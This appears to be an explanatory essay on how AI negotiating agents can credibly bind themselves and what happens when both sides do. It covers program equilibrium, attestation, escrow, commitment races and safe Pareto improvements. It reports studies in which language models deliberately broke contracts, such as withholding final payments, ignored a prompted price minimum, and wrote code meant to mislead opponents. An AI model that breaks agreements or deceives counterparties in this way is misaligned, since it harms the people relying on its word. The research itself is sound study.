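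## How can one AI agent prove to another that it is bound?

A laptop seller whose agent cannot go below $460 gains from this limit only if buyers believe it. Announcing the limit doesn't prove that the agent is bound by it, so the seller has to give buyers something they can check, such as the code that makes the decision or money the seller would lose by going below the limit.

### Programs that read each other

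Game theorists have studied what could happen if negotiators could read each other's code. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) builds on John von Neumann's point that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. In its model, each player gives a program to a shared computer, which shows every program the text of the others and runs them all. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player could do better by replacing only their own.

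Tennenholtz's main example is the prisoner's dilemma. Caspar Oesterheld, who works on such games at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a simple version in an interview with Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. Each player either takes $1 or gives the other player $3. Taking the dollar pays more whatever the other does, so both take it and get $1 each, though they would have got $3 each if both had given.

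Suppose both players submit a program that gives if the other program is identical to it and takes otherwise. The programs match, so each player gets $3. A player who submits any other program gets at most $1, because the opponent's program then takes. Neither player gains by switching, even though they play only once and have no reputation to protect.

Similarly, a shop that promises to match any competitor's price has in effect published a program, because rivals know how it will respond if they undercut it. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* notes that if all sellers make this promise, each has an incentive to charge the monopoly price, at their customers' expense.

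Comparing texts is a brittle test, though. Oesterheld points out that one extra space breaks the agreement. So does writing the same rule in different words, such as "if the programs differ, take; otherwise, give". Two companies that wrote their agents separately would almost never have identical code.

### Judging a program by what it does

A better program would check the other program's behaviour instead of its wording. It could run the other program and copy its choice, but two programs that do this would run each other forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this by adding randomness. With a small probability, say 5 per cent, the program cooperates without running the other one. Otherwise it runs the other program and copies its choice.

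If both players submit this program, each simulation starts another until one randomly cooperates without simulating its opponent. Each program then copies the choice it simulated, back up the chain, so both players cooperate. Cheating against this program earns less than cooperating. In Oesterheld's dollar game, a program that always takes the $1 would receive the $3 only 5 per cent of the time and average $1.15, while one that always gives would get $3.

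With a 5 per cent chance of stopping at each step, the chain is 20 programs long on average. Running it takes little compute if each program is a few lines of code, but a lot if each is a language model, and *A failed solution to open-source game theory* lists long running times among the weaknesses of this approach. The problem is worse with three bargainers, because each program would have to run two others, each of which would run two more. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by giving all the programs the same stream of random numbers, so that every branch eventually stops.

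A program can also reason about another program without running it. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies simple agents that look for mathematical proofs about their opponents. In the easiest case, which Oesterheld describes in the interview, a program cooperates if it can prove the statement "if I cooperate, the other program cooperates". When the other program is a copy that differs only in spacing, both halves of the statement describe the same calculation, so the proof is easy.

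A more ambitious program cooperates if it can prove that the other program will. When two such programs meet, each one's choice depends on the other's, but a result in logic called Löb's theorem shows that both will cooperate. By this theorem, a system that can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true" can also prove P. Let P be "both programs cooperate". If there were a proof of P, each program would find it and cooperate, which would make P true. The programs can prove this by reading the code, so by Löb's theorem they can also prove P, and both cooperate.

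The outcome depends on what the programs look for. Two programs that each searched for a proof that the other defects, and defected if they found one, would both defect by the same reasoning. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that a program that runs its opponent and one that proves things about its opponent will cooperate with each other, so their owners don't have to agree on a method beforehand.

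### A minimum of five dollars in one line

The responder in the ten-dollar ultimatum game needs much less than this. Its whole program could be "accept if the offer is $5 or more; otherwise refuse". A proposer that has read this line offers $5, and its own code can stay secret. Oesterheld compares this one-way transparency to an auctioneer who announces the rule for choosing the winner.

A proposer that couldn't follow the code could test it instead, offering one cent, then two cents, until the program accepted $5 on the 500th run. It would have more trouble with a responder that refuses only some of the time. Under the random rule that makes unfair offers unprofitable, a responder accepts $1 about 55 per cent of the time. A proposer that tested $1 once would probably see an acceptance and wrongly conclude that the responder always accepts low offers. It would have to run the test many times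 to learn that a $1 offer earns less on average than a $5 one.

Readable code makes an agent's minimum believable, but it doesn't determine how high that minimum should be. Tennenholtz proved that programs that can read each other can sustain any outcome in which each player gets at least what it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the ultimatum game, each player can hold the other to nothing, so every split of the $10 qualifies. A proposer could publish a program that never offers more than a cent, and if it faced the responder above, both would get nothing.

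The proposer also needs to know that the program it has read is the one that will answer its offer. Tennenholtz's shared computer guarantees this because it runs the same files that it shows. Two companies' agents usually run on their own servers, without that guarantee. Even the shared computer only works out what each program chooses. Tennenholtz notes that it need not have the authority to carry out those choices, so a seller's program may accept $460 for a laptop that the seller never sends.

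### Why showing the model is not enough

Most AI negotiators are language models, and their owners can't make them transparent simply by disclosing everything. A model's behaviour comes from its prompt and its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted in training. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, describe such weights as incomprehensible to other agents. Feeding one network's weights into another would take a huge amount of computing, and the second network couldn't interpret them. Cooper and colleagues add that it may be impossible to prove anything about what a large network will do.

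Prompts are easier to read, and Cooper and colleagues suggest treating a prompt as a program that the model interprets. But the model interprets it loosely. GPT-4.1, for example, sold to o3 for less than the minimum price in its prompt. A buyer who reads "never sell below $460" in a prompt learns what the seller wants, but can only guess whether the agent will comply.

The buyer could find out more by running a copy of the model with the same prompt, but could also use the copy to find a message that makes the real agent give in.

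The seller could also show the buyer a stubborn model but bargain with a flexible one. Remote attestation addresses this problem. Some processors can sign a statement that identifies exactly which program they have loaded, using a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The buyer checks the signature and compares the program's digital fingerprint with that of the published code.

Attestation depends on the chip and its maker. In 2018 Jo Van Bulck and colleagues extracted an attestation key from Intel's processors, and anyone with the key could sign false statements. Attestation also identifies a program without explaining how it works. If the program is a language model, the buyer learns which model is running but still can't reliably predict its behavior.

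Attestation is more useful for the short program outside the model that blocks any acceptance below the minimum. The seller can publish those few lines, use the chip to attest that every acceptance must pass through them, and keep everything else private, including his true limit. Similarly, Oesterheld says that firms don't publish the code of their stock-trading programs because their competitors would profit from it.

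All of this binds the agent, but the seller could still list the same laptop through a second agent with no minimum price. To rule that out, the buyer needs a promise that binds the seller.

### Money that the owner would lose

A contract can bind the owner if breaking it carries a penalty. The simplest arrangement is escrow, where a third party holds money until both sides have met the terms. The buyer pays $460 to the escrow service, the seller sees that the money is there and sends the laptop, and the service pays the seller once the laptop arrives. The seller no longer has to trust the buyer to pay, but both have to trust the service.

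Escrow of this kind makes sure both sides carry out a deal they have already made. To make a refusal believable, the seller has to risk his own money, much like the house buyer in Schelling's essay. Suppose the seller would accept as little as $400, and he deposits $60 that he forfeits if he sells for less than $460. A sale at $459 would gain him $59 and lose him $60, so he refuses.

But the buyer doesn't know that the seller's limit is $400. If it were $300, the seller would gain $120 by selling at $420 and still be $60 ahead after losing the deposit. A buyer who suspects this will keep pushing, so the seller needs a larger deposit to convince buyers who think his limit is low. The larger deposit costs him nothing as long as he keeps to his minimum and the arrangement works as planned.

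A smart contract can hold the deposit and pay it out automatically. It is a program that runs on a blockchain, a shared public record that no single party controls. The buyer can read the rule and see the money. The buyer also can't pay anyone to release the seller, as was possible with the bet in Schelling's example.

But the program can act only on what the record contains. If the seller records a sale at $460 and privately refunds $40, the seller keeps the deposit despite selling below the minimum. The program also can't tell whether the laptop works. A court could look into both, but a case over a used laptop would cost more than the dispute is worth.

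### Do models keep their agreements?

Without enforcement, today's models often break their contracts. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol play a caterer and a customer. The two sides negotiated a contract in ordinary English and then carried it out over 11 weeks, during which ingredient prices could change and food could spoil. No court or program enforced the terms. The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, though about 15 per cent of the contracts left one side worse off than it would have been without a deal.

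To test whether the models would keep their word, the researchers gave them 180 prewritten contracts and paired them with a program that honoured the contract for as long as the other side did. As customers, GPT-5.6 Sol agents broke the contract in 90 per cent of games, typically by withholding the final payment after the caterer had delivered everything. They earned about 6 per cent more than a customer program that kept to the terms. As caterers, the three models broke the contract first in these shares of games:

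| Caterer | Broke the contract first | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.7% | 53.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.9% | 54.7 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16.1% | 40.7 |
| Program that tries to comply | 2.8% | 49.0 |

The models broke easy contracts about as often as difficult ones, so the breaches weren't mainly due to bad luck with ingredients. An automated analysis of the models' written reasoning classed 94 per cent of the customers' breaches and 56 per cent of the caterers' as deliberate.

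Backward induction explains the withheld final payment. Once the last meal has arrived, a customer who cares only about money has no reason to pay for it. Escrow would remove this particular temptation by collecting the money before the meal arrived.

An owner can also prompt the agent to honour its contracts. When Sajja and colleagues forbade the models to break the contract first, or told them they would deal with the same partner again, breaches fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent, though the models usually earned less. But the other side can't see the prompt, so it has no more reason to trust the agent.

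*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested what enforcement adds. Two copies of the same model crossed a small board of red and blue squares, and each move used up a chip of the square's colour. One player started with red chips and the other with blue, so they often needed each other's help. Players who reached the goal scored 20 points plus 5 for each leftover chip, and players who didn't reach it scored nothing. The experiment covered 80 boards and six models: GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two Llama models and two Qwen models.

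Players could promise to pay for each other's moves, but nothing forced them to keep these promises. They broke 32 per cent of them on average, with Haiku 4.5 breaking 1 per cent and the smaller Qwen model 94 per cent. Together, the players earned 77 per cent of the highest possible joint score.

In some games, the players could first negotiate a contract on who would give up chips for which squares. Another model turned the agreement into short structured code, and once both players approved it, the game moved the chips automatically. A player who had no chip left to hand over scored zero. With these contracts, the joint score rose to 89 per cent of the maximum.

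Contracts in ordinary language did worse. The players again agreed on which squares to cover, but this time a judge model reread their conversation at every turn to decide whether the agreement covered the move. On boards where neither player could finish alone, this is how often both reached the goal:

| Agreement | Both players finished |
|---|---|
| Unenforced promises only | 61% |
| Contract in ordinary language, interpreted by a judge model | 46% |
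| Contract in code, carried out automatically | 79% |

The contracts in ordinary language covered about as many squares as those in code. Players still needed some further trades under both kinds, but those with a contract in ordinary language proposed fewer than half as many as those with one in code. They trusted the contract more than its terms justified, and when they turned down a trade, they usually explained that the contract already took care of things.

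The contracts didn't help the stronger player exploit the weaker one, either. On boards where one player could finish alone and the other needed help, code contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68 per cent and left the stronger player's roughly unchanged. In about half of these games, the players agreed to cover the same number of squares for each other, although the stronger player could have finished without a deal. Each model played most boards only once, and only against itself, so these results may not apply to agents from different companies.

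### Can models read each other's code?

A published program can reassure another agent only if that agent understands it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave a dozen models the code of 239 human-written strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers removed comments and descriptive class names, and 84 per cent when they replaced every name in the code with gibberish. Models did worse on strategies that made random choices, so a responder that refuses at random would probably be harder to predict.

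Reading a responder's program can change a proposer's offer even when the reading is imperfect. In the ten-dollar game where 20 per cent of responders refuse anything below $4, an angry message was too weak a sign of refusal to justify a $4 offer. If the proposer instead reads each responder's program and judges 88 per cent of them correctly, a responder it judges to be a refuser has a 65 per cent chance of being one. Offering $4 is worthwhile when that chance is above 40 per cent.

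That calculation assumes that nobody writes code to mislead the reader. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents running on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. After each of ten stages, the agents could read the opponent's last program and rewrite their own. The agents instructed to deceive were the only ones that often wrote code that seemed mainly intended to mislead the opponent, but they didn't do much better than their opponents.

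The agents' programs inspected the other side's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards, when the agents could adapt to the opponent's earlier moves. Seeing the other side's code is therefore most useful to agents with no history together, such as two strangers haggling over a laptop. But the experiment guaranteed that every agent saw its opponent's real code, and strangers would find that guarantee the hardest part to arrange.

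*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares several other ways of getting models to cooperate. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, played four games in which each player gains by not cooperating. At first, the newer models almost never cooperated. The researchers then added one mechanism at a time, letting the models play repeatedly, see records of each other's past choices, hand their decisions to a mediator, or sign a contract that moved points between them.

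The contracts change how many points each choice earns. In the study's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. Suppose a contract makes anyone who defects give the other player 2 points. Cooperating then earns 2 points and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does, so neither player has to trust the other.

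The mediator is an outsider that announces in advance what it will do. For example, it might cooperate on behalf of both players if both hand over their decision, and defect on behalf of a player who does so alone. This resembles Tennenholtz's program, except that the players trust one outsider instead of comparing texts. In the table, 0 per cent means that everyone defects and 100 per cent that everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which users gradually switched to the models that earned more:

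| Mechanism | Gain from cooperation, all models | Gain after users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Records of past choices, with partners' histories | 23% | not measured |
| Records of past choices only | 32% | not measured |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Records did much worse than in Nowak and colleagues' simulation, where information about past acceptances was enough to raise offers. The models even cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with a newcomer. Tewolde and colleagues prove that all these mechanisms can support full cooperation in theory, so the differences come from how well models use them. For records, the proof covers the version that includes partners' histories. They leave programs that read each other to future work, so we can't tell from this study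 how readable code would rank.

### Compared with an angry face

How these devices compare with anger depends on what it costs to fake the signal, how easily the other side can read it, and what it binds:

| Signal | What faking it takes | How easy it is to read | What it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry face, in person | Some acting skill, and a loss of trust if it shows | At a glance, but a weak guide to who will refuse | The person, until the anger passes |
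| Angry message from an AI agent | Nothing | At a glance | Nothing |
| Published program on the owner's server | Running a different program | Easy if the program is short | The agent, if that program is really running |
| The same program with attestation | Breaking the chip's security | Easy if short, plus a signature to check | The agent, but not the owner's other agents |
| Deposit that the owner forfeits | A secret refund or a sale off the record | Easy if the rule is simple | The owner, up to the size of the deposit |

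The devices in the last two rows are harder to fake than an angry face and stay in force after anger would have faded. But anger needs no preparation. Strangers haggling over a used laptop can get angry without first agreeing on a chip maker, an escrow service or a contract format. For a cheap item, setting up any of these could cost more than a better price would bring.

A marketplace could spread that cost over thousands of sales. If it ran the agents of both buyers and sellers, as Anthropic did in its office market, it would play the same role as Tennenholtz's shared computer. It could enforce each seller's minimum price and show the buyer a notice that the agent cannot go lower. Buyers would then have to trust the marketplace instead of every seller, and the marketplace would have to stop sellers from quietly listing the same laptop somewhere else.

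## What happens when both sides can bind themselves?

A marketplace that can enforce a seller's minimum price can enforce a buyer's maximum just as easily. Suppose a laptop's owner would accept $400 but has bound his agent to refuse anything below $460. The buyer would pay up to $500 but has bound her agent to refuse anything above $440. Any price between $400 and $500 would suit both people, but their agents can't agree on one. Both people have used the same tactic as Schelling's house buyer, and together they lose the $100 they would have gained from a sale.

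### Ten dollars and two demands

Suppose two agents have $10 to split, and they split it evenly if neither is bound. Before the talks, each can try to bind itself to demanding $7, without knowing whether the other is doing the same. Each attempt works 80 per cent of the time. If only one agent is bound, the other accepts the remaining $3 because it is better than nothing. If both are bound, there is no deal.

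An agent that tries while the other holds back averages 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 5, or $6.60, and the other averages $3.40. If both try, both succeed 64 per cent of the time and get nothing. Each is the only one to succeed 16 per cent of the time, and both fail 4 per cent of the time, so each averages 0.16 × 7 + 0.16 × 3 + 0.04 × 5, or $1.80. These are one agent's average earnings:

| | The other tries | The other holds back |
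|---|---|---|
| This agent tries | $1.80 | $6.60 |
| This agent holds back | $3.40 | $5.00 |

An agent does better to try to bind itself if the other holds back, and to hold back if the other tries. Game theorists call this kind of game Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If one agent tries and the other holds back, neither would gain by switching and no money is wasted. But each would rather be the one that tries, and nothing in the game determines which it will be.

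If the agents can't settle that, there is one other equilibrium, in which each tries half the time. An agent then earns $4.20 on average whether it tries or holds back, so neither can do better by changing how often it tries. Both are bound in 16 per cent of negotiations, so 16 per cent of the money is lost. Two agents that couldn't bind themselves would have received $5 each.

### Stronger commitments, more clashes

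The loss depends on how reliable the commitments are and how much the agents demand:

| Chance that an attempt works | How often each agent tries, if the demand is $7 | Chance of no deal, if the demand is $7 | Chance of no deal, if the demand is nearly $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Always | 4% | 4% |
| 40% | Always | 16% | 16% |
| 80% | Half the time | 16% | 64% |
| 95% | 42% of the time | 16% | 90% |

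With a demand of $7, the loss stops growing once attempts to commit succeed 40 per cent of the time. Beyond that point, agents try less often as commitments become more reliable, and the two effects cancel out.

Agents that can choose their own demands have no reason to stop at $7, because an unbound opponent will accept almost anything. Suppose one agent tries to bind itself to nearly the whole $10, with an 80 per cent chance of success. The other averages about $1 if it holds back, since it gets $5 only when the attempt fails. It averages about $1.80 if it tries the same thing, so both always try. Nearly two thirds of negotiations then fail because both agents have bound themselves to nearly the whole $10.

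Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen (2008) proved a general version of this result. If attempts to commit cost little and each succeeds with probability *q*, less than one, the talks end in conflict with probability *q*². If attempts always succeed, an agent facing a demand for everything gains nothing by committing, so even a tiny cost can deter it. One side may then take the whole sum, although an outcome with a high chance of conflict is also possible. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* points out that conflict is unavoidable only if the parties must commit before the talks begin and can't be sure of succeeding.

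An earlier model, in Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982), lets each bargainer back out of a demand at a cost that only that bargainer knows. Dutta (2011) reports in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* that Crawford showed every equilibrium includes some chance of disagreement if high costs are unlikely. The ten-dollar example suggests that this happens because a clash is unlikely when attempts to commit seldom work, so both sides try.

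People given real commitment power have done much better than these models predict. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had people divide €12 in an ultimatum game in which the proposer kept €2 if the talks failed. In one version, the responder could first make an irrevocable commitment to a minimum. A responder who cared only about money should have demanded €10, but responders asked for about half. When both sides could commit at the same time, they stayed even closer to an equal split. In later rounds, participants lost almost no money in either version, while the ordinary ultimatum game still had many refusals. Participants could make incompatible demands, but most thought of the same compatible one, about half each.

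### Bargainers who might be obstinate

A bargainer can also cause a loss by pretending to be bound. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) studies negotiations in which each side may be an obstinate type, who demands a fixed share and never accepts less. An AI agent with a hard-coded minimum is an obstinate type, and flexible agents can imitate it.

Suppose two bargainers each demand $7 out of $10, and each has a 1 per cent chance of being obstinate. A flexible bargainer would take $3 rather than nothing, but would much rather the other side gave in first. If each day of delay costs bargainers 1 per cent of what they end up with, waiting another day costs 3 cents of the available $3 and brings an extra $4 if the other side gives in. A 0.75 per cent chance of that happening is just enough to make waiting worthwhile.

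In equilibrium, flexible bargainers give in at that daily rate, and some hold out for about 600 days. By then, each side is certain the other is obstinate. Giving in on the first day is as good as any other plan, so a flexible bargainer averages only $3, and the two sides together lose more than 40 per cent of the money. Almost all of this loss comes from delay, because a permanent deadlock requires two obstinate bargainers, which has a one in 10,000 chance of happening.

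Making delay less harmful to both sides doesn't reduce their total loss, because they hold out longer. If each day of delay did a tenth as much harm, they would hold out ten times as long. If only one side can easily wait, it gets most of the money. A program that loses little by haggling for weeks therefore has an advantage over a person who needs the laptop by Friday.

The loss can shrink if bargainers choose among several demands. Suppose one asks for $6 and the other for $7. By the same reasoning, the first gives in at a rate of 1.33 per cent a day and the second at 1 per cent. Holding out is therefore stronger evidence that the $6 bargainer is obstinate. To make up for this, the $7 bargainer has to give in immediately 68 per cent of the time. The $6 bargainer averages about $5, compared with $3 each when both ask for $7. Abreu and Gul show that if enough different demands are possible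 and real obstinacy becomes very rare, flexible bargainers make demands that nearly add up to the whole sum, and the delay disappears.

### Racing to commit first

If binding oneself helps only when the other side isn't yet bound, each side wants to do it early. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, calls this a commitment race. The post is about agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences. Such an agent will threaten anyone likely to give in, and it will give in to any credible threat it learns about in time. It therefore does best by committing before it learns what others have committed to.

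All the agents would be better off if they thought longer and learned more about each other before committing, but each gains by hurrying. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that resolve early on to punish anyone who bullies them. Their definitions of bullying differ slightly, because each counts it as bullying to demand more than a well-known bargaining formula allows, and they use different formulas. When they meet years later, they end up at war.

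Two agents that bind themselves to different but reasonable formulas can fail to reach a deal even when neither is trying to exploit the other. Suppose they share $10, but the second can't use more than $6. The Nash solution picks the split with the largest product of the two payoffs, which is $5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could have got, which is $6.25 for the first and $3.75 for the second. If the first agent has bound itself to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and the second to the Nash solution, their demands add up to $11.25 and they get nothing. Randomised refusal would reduce the expected loss, because the second agent could accept $3.75 just under 80 per cent of the time without making it profitable for the first to demand $6.25 instead of $5.

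*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued in April 2025 that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might be clever enough to avoid such races. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now defends only the narrower claim that the proposed solution could stop a small overlap between demands from turning into a disaster. Kokotajlo replies to such arguments that agents in a race commit early, when they know less than they will later.

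### Commitments that give way

One remedy is a commitment that gives way when it meets an incompatible one. In the ten-dollar game, an agent could demand $7 but accept $3 if the other side is already bound to demand $7. However, an opponent who knows this will bind itself unconditionally. In a research agenda from April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives this as a reason AIs might stick to unconditional demands even when they can make conditional ones.

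*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows how this can go wrong between programs that read each other's code. Two AI assistants are choosing a meeting time. The first owner gets 3 points from slot 1 and 1 point from slot 2, and the second owner gets the reverse. Slot 3 gives each of them 1 point, and they get nothing if the assistants don't agree. If each owner thinks the other has probably submitted a program that gives way to an unconditional demand, each submits an unconditional demand for the slot they prefer, and there is no meeting. This happens even though the programs can read each other perfectly, because the owners have to choose them before seeing each other's choice.

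A marketplace could impose a waiting period before commitments become binding, so that each side can see the other's demand and withdraw its own. But the agents might then compete to be the last to withdraw.

Some deals fail because the parties hide their limits, and programs could help with that. As Cooper and colleagues describe it, a proposal by DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) lets players disclose private information credibly. Each program simulates the others, plays its part of an agreed outcome if they play theirs, and otherwise holds any player who deviates to the lowest payoff it can. A laptop seller could then reveal a limit of $300 without trusting the buyer not to exploit it. But the players need a way to prove that what they disclose is true, and they still have to agree on an outcome.

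### Making a clash less costly

Another remedy keeps the agents' demands the same but changes what happens when those demands conflict. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) call such an improvement safe if it works however the negotiators would have behaved, so nobody needs to predict their behavior.

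Their example is a desert with oil reserves that two countries both want. Each country sends a negotiator, who can demand the desert or refrain. If both demand it and have armies, there is a war. Now suppose each country tells its negotiator to bring no army, but to treat two conflicting demands as though they would still lead to war. The countries could do this by basing the negotiators' pay on the original game. These are the results for the countries:

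| What the negotiators do | Original game | With the new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3 each | 1 each |
| One demands, one refrains | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Both refrain | 1 each | 1 each |

The negotiators face the same choices and rewards as before, so they should demand the desert as often as before. If each demands it a quarter of the time, as in the original game's symmetric equilibrium, the countries' average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that negotiators never choose an option that is always worse than another, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. Each country's instructions must apply only if the other country gives matching ones, since otherwise the other country could send an army against an unarmed neighbour.

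Reducing the penalty for a clash helps the negotiators only if they behave as though a clash were still costly. Suppose a clash in the ten-dollar game gave each agent $3 and sent the remaining $4 to charity. If the agents kept trying to bind themselves half of the time, each would average $4.68 instead of $4.20. But if they took the smaller penalty into account, both would always try, because trying would earn $3.72 against an agent that also tries, while holding back would earn $3.40. Each would then average $3.72, less than the $4.20 they would average with the full penalty.

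The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. It suggests that an agent should agree to soften clashes only with a counterpart that doesn't raise its demands as a result. This is hard to check, because the agent would need to know what the counterpart would have demanded without the agreement.

DiGiovanni and colleagues propose programs that renegotiate. Each program works out what would happen if both kept their original demands. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they adopt it. Otherwise they keep their demands. In the meeting example, two assistants that had demanded different slots could both switch to slot 3. The paper proves that each player expects to do at least as well with such a program as without it, provided it expects that nobody will punish it for being willing to renegotiate.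 Under similar assumptions, each player can expect at least its lowest payoff among the outcomes that waste nothing. In the ten-dollar game, that would be $3 if no split is more lopsided than 7 to 3.

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) found a way to avoid the waste altogether by involving an outsider. In the ten-dollar game, agents whose demands clash would still complete the deal, but give the whole $10 to someone who bought the right to it in advance. Each agent still gets nothing from a clash, so it has no reason to change its behaviour. The right pays $10 in 16 per cent of negotiations, so it is worth $1.60. If the agents sell it for that price and share the money, each averages $5, the same as if neither could bind itself.

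The agents must sell the right before they make any other commitments, because otherwise they could raise its price by making a clash more likely. The buyer must have no influence over the talks, and the agents shouldn't learn the price until after the talks, because knowing it could change what they expect of each other.

Agents may also have several safe improvements to choose from and disagree about which to use. In 50,000 random games of each size they tested, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that letting players pay each other made improvements more common and more valuable, but tended to make choosing between them harder. Checking compliance may be easier, since *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) shows that some safe improvements need only promises whose breach is visible afterwards, so the agents don't have to read each other's code.

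### Two angry people and two programs

Two angry people can also deadlock, as buyers and sellers did in the basketball jersey disputes when both grew angrier. But resentment alone doesn't make people hold out for more than half, so two resentful people can still make a deal unless they disagree about what an even split is. An AI agent's owner, by contrast, can set its minimum at $7 as easily as at $4.

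Anger also tends to come after an offer, so an angry person usually knows what the other side wants. A programmed commitment can come before either side knows anything about the other, and it doesn't fade as anger does. Kokotajlo notes that even a fictional avenger needed his father's murder to sustain a lifelong vendetta, whereas an AI would need only a change to its code. People who live among the same neighbours must also worry about their reputations, a concern that may restrain an AI agent less.

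If two copies of the same model have identical instructions and make no random choices, they will either both bind themselves or both hold back, so one can never demand while the other gives way. They get $5 each if both hold back, but $1.80 each if their instructions tell them to bind themselves whenever that would earn more against an unbound opponent.

Programs also have ways to avoid a clash that people lack. A program whose code is open to inspection can prove that it will drop a demand only if the other side does the same. Programs can also treat a harmless clash as a disaster when deciding what to demand, which would be difficult for a person who knew it was harmless. Lin and colleagues had language models rewrite an agent's code in response to the other agents' code, and this solved several standard coordination games. Taking turns avoids a clash because the agent that moves second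 can adapt, but in a negotiation over money neither agent wants to be the one that adapts.

It is unclear whether current models would use these methods unprompted. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's experience, the models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with a lot of explanation. The Center also worries that AIs or their developers will make crude early commitments that rule out better arrangements later.

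Most owners set their agents' limits before the agents meet and without seeing the other side's limits, as the two agents in the ten-dollar game did. A marketplace could prevent some clashes by showing each owner any limit the other has already set before accepting theirs. The owner who registered first would then tend to get the better price, so owners would hurry to register, perhaps before working out what the laptop was worth.
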